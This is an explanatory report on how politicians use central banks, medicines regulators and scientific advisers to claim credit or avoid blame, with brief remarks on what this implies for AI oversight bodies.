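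The pledge looked safe when Sunak made it, because forecasters already expected inflation to fall by about half. It looked riskier in the spring, when inflation fell more slowly than they had predicted and journalists began to ask what would happen if he missed the target. Sunak could have left the Bank to take the blame, but he had chosen to take responsibility himself. A politician whose main concern was avoiding blame would be unlikely to do this, so the episode counts against the strong form of Weaver's claim that politicians put avoiding blame ahead of claiming credit. It fits better with a politician who thinks he will probably succeed and wants some of the credit before the Bank gets it. In Argenton and colleagues' game, players were rewarded less for a fair result when a delegate had produced it, and a public promise in advance may help a politician recover some of that lost credit.

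### Powell, Cook and a president who wants lower rates

President Donald Trump has gone much further than Carter or Reagan. He wanted the Fed to cut interest rates faster than its chairman, Jerome Powell, was willing to. EconoFact's *The Risks of Politicizing the Federal Reserve* (2026) records that he called Powell "either corrupt or stupid" and predicted that "that jerk will be gone soon". The Department of Justice then opened a criminal investigation into Powell's testimony to Congress about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. Every former Fed chair objected, as did members of Congress, financiers and foreign central bankers.

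Trump also tried to dismiss a Fed governor, Lisa Cook. On 25 August 2025 he told her that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. The allegations concern two properties. She had described each as her primary residence, which can get a borrower a cheaper loan. Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers call it an inadvertent error. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113 years.

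Cook sued and stayed in office while the case went through the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 by five votes to four. The Court upheld the governors' removal protection as constitutional. It held that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer before removal takes effect, and that judges can review the president's reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's arguments would "transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026).

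The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause, nor did it fully define "cause". The majority found the government's definition, which covered any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", too lenient and Cook's narrower definition too strict. This leaves a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

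On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) describes the Fed as the one important exception. The majority justified the exception by comparing the Fed with the national banks that Congress chartered in the republic's early decades. An American AI regulator would have no such predecessor, so the Court would probably not uphold removal protection for its head, though that is an inference from two cases about other bodies.

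The ruling left Trump free to try again with proper notice, and he did. In August a White House aide gave Cook a deadline to answer the allegations, and on 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in early November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit. Cook then refused to attend the White House hearing, which her lawyers called unfair and predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is scheduled for 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). At the start of December 2026 she was still a governor.

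By then Trump had replaced Powell as chairman with Kevin Warsh, who might have been expected to deliver the cuts. Instead, Warsh said on 1 July that the Fed would remain independent and seek to bring inflation down (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026), and in September the Fed raised its rate. Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee for forcing the increase (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Blaming Warsh would have drawn attention to Trump's decision to appoint him.

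### What the attacks imply

Politicians should leave a central bank's powers and people alone, whether they want a scapegoat or a credible commitment to low inflation. Loud criticism serves the first aim but undermines the second, because every demand for lower rates gives firms and investors a reason to doubt the commitment.

Congress in Volcker's time behaved much as the scapegoat account predicts. Reagan said little and reappointed Volcker, which fits the commitment account better, although a president who expected to campaign on low inflation might have done the same. Trump's insults to Powell fit the scapegoat account, but his attempt to remove Cook does not. If it succeeds, his appointees will have a majority on the board (Rugaber 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*), and voters will find it easier to hold him responsible for what the board does.

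The rule p × s × B > C allows for this, because a president who badly wants lower rates may value control (part of C) more than protection from blame. Trump may also think he can have most of the control and most of the protection. Four governors are a majority of the seven-member board but only a third of the twelve people who vote on rates, so he could still blame reserve bank presidents. The September increase showed how that could work. Even so, the simplest reading of the Cook case is that Trump wants control of the policy, a motive that an account of delegation based on blame alone leaves out.

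Credible commitment has difficulties of its own, and the Volcker years expose them. A standard textbook relation makes the point:

π = πᵉ − k(u − u*),

where π is inflation, πᵉ the inflation that firms and workers expect, u unemployment, u* its normal level, and k a measure of how strongly unemployment holds prices down. Suppose inflation is 10 per cent, the central bank wants 4, and k is 1. If everyone believes the bank, πᵉ falls to 4 and unemployment needn't rise at all. If nobody does, πᵉ stays at 10 and unemployment has to rise 6 points above normal. If people half believe it and expect 7, the rise is 3 points.

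Goodfriend and King (2005) use a more elaborate model in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation* to argue that the real costs of bringing inflation down came mainly from imperfect credibility. Their key evidence is that long-term interest rates rose and then stayed high while the Fed was tightening, which suggests that investors expected inflation to return. The Fed was legally independent in 1979, as it had been throughout the inflation of the 1970s, but this had not made its promises believable. They became believable because the Fed allowed a severe recession to continue and politicians, for whatever reason, did not stop it.

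The British experience fits the commitment account better. When the new Labour government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, yields on long-term government bonds fell, as they should if investors now expected less inflation. The blame account does not explain that fall. It also does not easily explain the timing, since Labour had just won a huge majority and had no failure to blame on someone else.

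On balance, commitment seems to explain better than blame avoidance why governments make central banks independent, and why so many people with no blame to avoid defended Powell. Blame avoidance better explains how politicians talk about the banks afterwards. The two motives can coexist for decades because both require politicians to leave decisions to the banks, but they diverge when a politician wants to take those decisions back.

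### A number that anyone can check

Unlike nearly all other technical bodies, central banks have one published target that anyone can compare with the result. In Britain the Treasury sets the target, currently 2 per cent inflation, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. An elected politician is therefore responsible for the target, and the Bank for meeting it. This division makes it harder to obscure who is to blame, but it doesn't establish how much of a miss is the Bank's fault when, for example, a war has doubled the price of gas.

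The US Congress asked the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but did not define stable prices with a number. The Fed set its own inflation target of 2 per cent in 2012. The Levy Institute (2025), an economic research organisation, objects that the number is arbitrary and that Congress never endorsed it. This arrangement is convenient for legislators, who can criticise the Fed for missing the target, for hitting it at the expense of jobs, or for having chosen it.

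AI oversight has no equivalent of the monthly inflation rate to show how much danger advanced models pose, and harms prevented by testing don't appear in any statistic. If a minister accused an AI institute of failing, there would be no agreed number that the institute could use to defend itself or that the public could use to check the accusation.

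## Medicines agencies: how blame tilts decisions towards delay or approval

Medicines agencies have no single measure of performance like the inflation rate for central banks, so the public judges them mainly by the mistakes it can see. Journalists can interview people harmed by a drug that should not have been approved, but people harmed by the delay of a good drug usually don't know that the delay harmed them. When politicians delegate drug approval, they pass some of the blame for mistakes to an agency that has its own reasons to avoid it. The agency will tend to delay too much unless the harm from delay is made equally visible.

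### Victims with names and victims without

From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it for morning sickness. The drug deformed the limbs and organs of about 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale there. The Cato Institute's *FDA's Dr. Nos*, a critique of the agency, cites Europe's approval of thalidomide as an example of the kind of error that legislators and the media notice.

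The harm from delaying a good drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a new drug would save 1,000 of them. If the agency's review takes a year longer than necessary, 1,000 people die who could have lived, but nobody can tell which of the 10,000 they were, so their families blame the disease. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that such errors are corrected slowly because they cause no specific problem for anyone to complain about.

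Thalidomide also changed American law, though the law did not begin with it. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, according to a court judgment on Justia, a legal website. The bill was in trouble until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed it that October. Previously, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. The new law required the FDA's positive approval, as well as proof that the drug worked. (Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so that second requirement would not have stopped it.)

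The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the law had cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60 per cent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. But the flow had started to fall before 1962, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless, so his figure does not measure delay errors.

In the same year, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he was "unable to find a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. A column in Jewish World Review calls the first remark strong evidence that the FDA is too cautious. But Schmidt was an interested party, since he ran an agency that was "buffeted by frequent congressional hearings", according to the FDA's short official biography, *Alexander Schmidt*.

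The remark is also out of date, because delay has identifiable victims too when patients organise. In 1988 AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In a July 2026 statement for a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member criticised the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder.

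### The approval threshold

A simple formula shows how far unequal blame can move a decision. Let q be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product is harmful. L(release) is the loss from approving a harmful product, and L(delay) is the loss from holding back a good one. Approval has an expected loss of q × L(release), and refusal has one of (1 − q) × L(delay). The agency should approve when

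q × L(release) < (1 − q) × L(delay),

which rearranges to

q < L(delay) / (L(delay) + L(release)).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the agency should approve anything more likely to be good than harmful. But if the losses to patients are equal and the agency is blamed for only a tenth of those from delay, minimising blame lowers its threshold to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09.

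Suppose an agency must approve or refuse 100 drugs, each with a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and each wrong decision does patients 1 unit of harm. Approving them all would cause 30 units of harm on average, and refusing them all would cause 70. But if the agency is blamed for all the harm from wrong approvals and only a tenth of the harm from wrong refusals, it can expect 30 units of blame for approving them all and 7 for refusing them all. An agency minimising blame would therefore refuse all 100, causing 40 more units of harm on average than if it had approved them.

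A real agency can also ask for another trial, which reduces the uncertainty but takes time. Excessive caution may therefore show up more as long reviews and large trials than as refusals. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews typically took more than two years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. According to a Hoover Institution article, the supervisor cared more about this than about getting the product to patients. This is a single anecdote from a man who later became a critic of the FDA, but it describes the motive unusually clearly.

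An agency should set a very low threshold for a headache pill that might destroy the liver, so a threshold below 0.5 doesn't prove that the agency is avoiding blame. To detect a tilt, researchers need separate estimates of how much each error harms patients.

### Too strict for twenty diseases, too lax for five

Companies normally design a trial so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States if the aim were to minimise harm to patients.

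Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version under the same title, set out the method. They measured the severity of a disease as

(D + Y) / (D + N),

where D is the number of deaths it causes in a year, N is the number of people living with it, and Y is the years they live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is. Severity stands for the cost, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. For the cost of approving a useless drug with side effects, they used 0.07 for every disease, which they got by applying the same formula to injuries from medical treatment. They assumed even odds that a drug works. They also counted the harm that the trial itself does, by giving some participants a useless drug and by making everyone else wait for a good one.

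| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug (standard: 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

The approval threshold explains the pattern. For pancreatic cancer it is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 0.91, so a drug is worth approving even if it is probably useless, because the patients have little to lose. For prostate cancer it is 0.42. In the 2015 results the standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including prostate cancer, breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

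The standard is too lax for diabetes, which doesn't fit the idea that fear of blame set it, because such fear would probably have made it too strict almost everywhere. Habit explains the result at least as well. Montazerhodjat and Lo write that trial designers took the conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A fixed rate might still protect officials from blame, since a reviewer who applies the usual standard is hard to criticise. That would make it a policy strategy in Hood and colleagues' sense, though the calculation doesn't test this.

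The calculation is also about a statistical convention, and the FDA's actual decisions can be stricter or looser. The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 times. But it often accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat deadly diseases. The single figure of 0.07 for side effects would also badly understate the harm of a drug as dangerous as thalidomide.

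### Reputation as an alternative to blame

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, attributes the FDA's behaviour to concern for its reputation. In his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, he argues that the agency's power depends on its standing with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and Congress. They judge its technical skill and results, and whether it follows proper procedures and protects the public.

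An agency that only wanted to escape blame would give in to its loudest critics, whereas one that values its reputation may accept some bad press to show companies that it means what it says. Reputation also gives the FDA a reason to wait, because it can approve a drug next year that it refuses today, while withdrawing a drug amounts to a public admission of error. But slowness can hurt its reputation too. Carpenter found in earlier work that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had well-funded patient groups and more news coverage, which suggests that organised patients make delay more damaging to the agency.

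This account explains more of the facts than blame avoidance does, but it is harder to refute because almost any decision will please some audience. It can be tested only if researchers specify beforehand which audience matters most.

Companies' behaviour makes it harder to infer an agency's motives from its errors. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* starts from the premise that the cases before a regulator rarely arrive by chance, because companies choose what to submit. If a strict agency deters weak applications, it may refuse few drugs and look lenient.

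### Deadlines

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Anyone could now see delay by counting missed deadlines, even though nobody can count the patients who die waiting for a drug.

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the consequences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe kind. They reported problems with 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the others.

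The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The risk was about three times as high near a deadline, down from nearly five times in the original figures. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change the ratio substantially.

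The FDA could meet the deadlines by either approving or refusing a drug, but it could no longer prolong the review, which is the safest course for an official who fears blame. Some reviewers may therefore have approved drugs they still had doubts about. But difficult drugs also take longer to review, so they tend to reach the deadline anyway, and they may be riskier even when the review isn't rushed. The comparison group mixes drugs approved early with drugs approved late, so the headline percentages cannot separate the two explanations.

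### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a clearer case of a tilt towards release. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they looked likely to fail. After analysing more data, the company reported that one trial had shown a small benefit at the high dose and the other none. In November 2020 a committee of outside advisers considered whether the FDA could treat the better trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

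The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under a procedure called accelerated approval. This procedure lets the agency accept a drug's effect on a biological marker if that effect is reasonably likely to mean a benefit for patients. The marker in this case was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's and that aducanumab clears. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope* reports that the switch to accelerated approval surprised observers and that some of the agency's own units had opposed it. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

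Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, would have had to pay most of the bill. In April 2022 Medicare agreed to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, which left almost no market for it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was abandoning the drug.

An agency that mainly feared blame for approving a bad drug would have followed its advisers, whose opposition would have helped it defend a refusal. But patient groups had lobbied for approval, and the FDA had not approved a new Alzheimer's drug since 2003, so officials may have expected a refusal to cause more anger. In the approval formula, an agency blamed for only a tenth of the losses from release has a threshold of about 0.91. Some officials also sincerely believed the results of the better trial. Congressional investigators stressed a third possibility,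 that the FDA had grown too close to Biogen. Fortune's *Alzheimer’s drug approval by FDA ‘rife with irregularities,’ Congress finds* (2022) reports that two House committees, after an 18-month investigation, called the process "rife with irregularities" and criticised an "atypical collaboration" with the company. Congress was again investigating an approval, as Schmidt would have expected.

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021. Alzheimer's patients in Europe were also waiting for new treatments, so the disease alone doesn't explain why the FDA approved the drug.

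### The AstraZeneca pauses

On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, three of them fatal, among 1.6 million vaccinated people, or about one case in 230,000. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries that had paused resumed within days, though Denmark never did.

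The difference between the two kinds of victim is especially clear with vaccines, because doctors give them to healthy people. Someone who dies of an unusual blood clot a week after an injection is an obvious victim, but a person who catches COVID-19 after their vaccination appointment was cancelled is hard to pick out among thousands of other infected people.

Governments disagreed about whose decision it was. Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, called the pause a technical decision, not a political one, and cited the advice of the country's vaccine regulator. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, called Italy's pause political and said it followed from other countries' decisions. His explanation is plausible, because once Germany and France had stopped, a minister who kept using the vaccine would have had to answer alone for any further death.

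Whether the pauses were delay errors depends on the patient. The European agency confirmed in April that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause the clots, and several countries then restricted it to older people. Even a short pause was probably a mistake for a 70-year-old, who was in far more danger from COVID-19, but it may well have been right for a 25-year-old who could soon get a different vaccine. The pauses may also have done longer-lasting harm by contributing to the distrust that pollsters found later that month, when more people in Germany, France and Spain thought the vaccine unsafe than safe.

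### Political intervention at the FDA

The FDA's independence rests mostly on custom. Its commissioner has no protection against removal, and the health secretary can override its decisions. In 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius openly overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, so it was clear that the decision was hers.

Intervention has become much more common since 2025 and has pushed in both directions. Marty Makary, President Trump's choice for FDA commissioner, appointed Vinay Prasad to oversee vaccines and biological drugs. Perrone (2026), in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*, reports that Prasad repeatedly overruled his staff to restrict who could get new COVID-19 vaccines. In February 2026, Prasad refused even to consider Moderna's flu vaccine. The FDA reversed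 that decision after the company promised a formal challenge and appealed to the White House.

Companies developing drugs for rare diseases met similar resistance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports about 20 rejections and refusals for such drugs in the eight months to March 2026. In an account published by the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026), a former reviewer says they left the agency because of political pressure not to recommend approving one of these drugs.

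The pressure over e-cigarettes was to approve them. *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026) cites four people who said Makary resigned in May 2026 because the administration had decided to authorise fruit-flavoured products that he opposed. Anti-abortion groups had meanwhile accused him of dragging out a review of mifepristone, an abortion pill that has been on the market for 25 years.

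Fear of blame explains little of this. Officials who wanted to avoid blame would have let career scientists decide on vaccines and held them responsible afterwards. Instead, Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reports complaints from former officials and industry leaders that political appointees were shutting those scientists out. Twelve former commissioners from both parties warned publicly that the upheaval could endanger Americans' health. Conviction seems a better explanation for the restrictions on vaccines, and lobbying seems a better explanation for the decisions on e-cigarettes.

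The search for a new commissioner ran into the same disputes. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination in November 2026 after she lost support in the Senate over vaccines, abortion pills and flavoured vapes, according to Gardner's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026). On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner, one of his advisers, as acting commissioner. She had earlier pushed for more scrutiny of Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

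Kennedy gains control over the FDA this way, but he probably loses some of its value as a scapegoat. A scapegoat has to seem independent, as Kane argued of the Federal Reserve, and Kennedy would have trouble claiming that an agency run by his own adviser is independent.

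## COVID-19: what "following the science" did to advice and decisions

Science advisers have less formal power than medicines agencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government took its scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had no power to close schools or reopen pubs. Yet ministers kept telling the public that they were "following the science", as if SAGE had made the decisions. AI evaluators are in a similar position, though this report is inferring that lessons from the pandemic apply to AI.

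Much of the evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge. Her report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, appeared on 20 November 2025.

### Who asked the questions and who saw the answers

SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it in an emergency and chooses scientists to suit the problem. Patrick Vallance, then the adviser, chaired it through the pandemic with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. Sub-groups, including one for modelling the epidemic and one for behavioural science, did much of the detailed work.

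In the first months, most of the questions came from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee. From May 2020 a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over. The modellers also chose many of their own questions. The official questions were often poor, either too detailed for the evidence or too vague to answer. Departments sometimes bypassed the system by going straight to a sub-group.

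SAGE gave its answers in minutes, which set out a consensus and went to officials and ministers across government. The minutes left out minority views and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. The two advisers did not report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, to protect it from political influence. As a result, the scientists rarely knew what had become of their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, told Hallett that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

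In the spring of 2020, ministers claimed to follow advice that hardly anyone could check, because by custom the government released SAGE's minutes only after an emergency was over. It published a first batch of papers on 20 March 2020, the names of consenting participants on 4 May, and the minutes of all the meetings so far on 29 May, more than nine weeks after the first lockdown began. After that, it normally published minutes within two weeks.

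### March 2020

The government's first plan was to slow the epidemic rather than stop it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that cases were several times higher than previously estimated and that the plan risked overwhelming hospitals. The government advised people to keep their distance from each other on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Some version of "following the science" featured at 15 of its 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April.

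In those early weeks, ministers' claim to be following the science was largely true. *Please follow the science but not too much*, from the Institute of Development Studies, recounts that two parliamentary committees later found ministers had followed SAGE's "fatalistic" advice too closely and so locked down too late. The political scientist Paul Cairney also found that ministers broadly did what their advisers recommended at this stage, but his 2021 article on what "guided by the science" meant in practice stresses that ministers had defined the problem and chosen whom to ask. Scientists who worked inside the system on the government's terms had far more influence than critics outside it.

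The advisers also made mistakes. Vallance told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, the BBC reported.

The scientists' advice depended partly on what they thought ministers would accept. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, told Hallett that the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. It spent less time on them in early March than it should have, he said, because it was "not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Anthony Costello, a professor of global health, testified that officials had asked the modellers only about slowing the spread, not about testing and contact tracing (NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 2 week 3*). Some of the scientists were therefore waiting for a sign that ministers would consider a lockdown,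 even though ministers were relying on scientists to tell them when one was necessary.

*Science advice in a crisis* (2020), a report by the Institute for Government, a think tank, drew on interviews with officials and SAGE members. It concluded that ministers had looked to scientists for judgements only politicians could make, and that this helped to delay the first lockdown. That seems right, but ministers would probably have been late even if they had never talked of "following the science", because testing was scarce and the country's plans were designed for influenza. The institute thought chaotic decision-making at the top of government was a greater problem than SAGE's narrow range of expertise.

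### The restaurant subsidy and the circuit breaker

By summer the government was following the science much less closely. On 4 July it lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk. In August its Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of restaurant meals, up to £10 a head, from Monday to Wednesday. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, launched the scheme by carrying plates to diners in a London restaurant. Witnesses told the Inquiry that Whitty, Vallance and the members of SAGE had not been consulted (openDemocracy), and the Inquiry's report described the scheme as "devised in the absence of any scientific advice" (BBC).

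Sunak defended the scheme by saying that the government had already approved the reopening of restaurants, and that advisers had several weeks to object between the announcement and the start. The economist Thiemo Fetzer estimated that the scheme caused between 8 and 17 per cent of new clusters of infection that summer, although the effect of the subsidy is hard to separate from that of the reopening. Ministers had said the science was behind the painful decision to close restaurants, but Sunak treated the scheme as his own and claimed the credit for bringing customers back.

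In September, SAGE recommended a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to stop infections rising out of control. Johnson had just limited gatherings to six people (the "rule of six"), and on 20 September he heard from scientists on both sides of the argument. Edmunds warned him that waiting would mean far more cases. Johnson told the Inquiry that he respected Edmunds but had always put him "at the gloomier end of the spectrum", and that he wanted to give the rule of six a chance (*Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, 2023). SAGE had warned that such measures were unlikely to work, according to the Inquiry's executive summary, which appears in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). A paper for the chancellor called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but it did not analyse the economic cost of going without one.

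Johnson rejected the advice, and England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November. Hallett found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown, or possibly avoided it.

Johnson was entitled to disagree with SAGE. Advisers can estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but weighing those against lost jobs and missed schooling is a political judgement. A minister who acknowledges this accepts the blame if the judgement turns out badly. The public learned of the disagreement on 12 October, when the government published SAGE's September minutes, which made it harder to present the policy as SAGE's. The leader of the opposition called for a circuit-breaker lockdown the next day.

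### The Inquiry's verdict and its 23,000 deaths

Hallett concluded that "following the science" blurred the line between advice and policy, which obscured ministers' accountability for their decisions. She also thought the phrase misrepresented science by implying a single settled view, when SAGE's minutes condensed a range of opinions that changed with the evidence. She judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality but found that it was less useful because the government lacked clear objectives. Overall, she found that all four UK governments had done "too little, too late".

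Her most widely reported finding was that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The number comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted it to data on the epidemic in England, including in care homes, then ran it again with the measures a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with an uncertainty range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 lives.

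A week's delay matters so much because infections grow exponentially early in an epidemic. If they double every three and a half days, acting a week earlier means acting when there are a quarter as many.

The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000 deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the word overstated the certainty (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had also told the regulator that the calculation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The figure is therefore an estimate of the effect of introducing both earlier, and the lockdown accounts for only part of it. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came too late (*Ben Connah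 to Ed Humpherson*). The summary had exaggerated what science had settled, which the Inquiry had criticised ministers for doing.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if both sets of measures had come a week earlier. The statistician Simon Wood argues that infections were probably already falling before each of England's lockdowns, which would mean the late lockdown caused far fewer deaths. But even if he is right, the voluntary measures and the public's caution must have caused the fall, and either would have saved more lives if it had come a week sooner. The case that the government acted too late is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of deaths. It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to ministers, since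 their advisers were late too.

### Value judgements presented as science

Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the Inquiry that ministers had used "following the science" as a "shield" to hide their own part in unpopular decisions. Vallance said people had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". Both watched ministers closely, but their impressions do not prove a motive.

Secrecy about economic advice made the problem worse. The government published SAGE's papers but not the Treasury's advice, which influenced the easing of restrictions in the summer of 2020. The public could therefore read only the scientific part of the government's reasons, which is a form of blame obfuscation even if nobody planned it.

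The second lockdown led to a clearer case of blame shifting. The government justified it partly with draft "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody acts. Ministers and journalists treated these scenarios as forecasts. When they did not come true, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers, even though the modellers had not presented them as forecasts.

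### Advisers who narrow their advice

Edmunds's remark about political acceptability more likely reflects the modellers' lack of guidance than a fear of recommending something unpopular. Nobody had told them what ministers wanted to achieve or had ruled out, so they spent their limited time on the options that seemed realistic. By September they knew that ministers would order a lockdown if necessary, and SAGE plainly recommended one.

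SAGE's minutes also narrowed the advice by recording a single consensus view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, objected that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that if Johnson had received a range of opinions, he would have asked Whitty and Vallance which to believe, and one person's view would have replaced the group's. Hallett broadly agreed with Van-Tam, but wanted future minutes to give levels of confidence and a list of options. These changes would also make it harder for ministers to claim that the science had left them no choice.

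### Abuse of named scientists

In June 2021 two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Strangers threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and police asked the family to leave home for a few days. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and said she did not know whether she would serve on an advisory group again.

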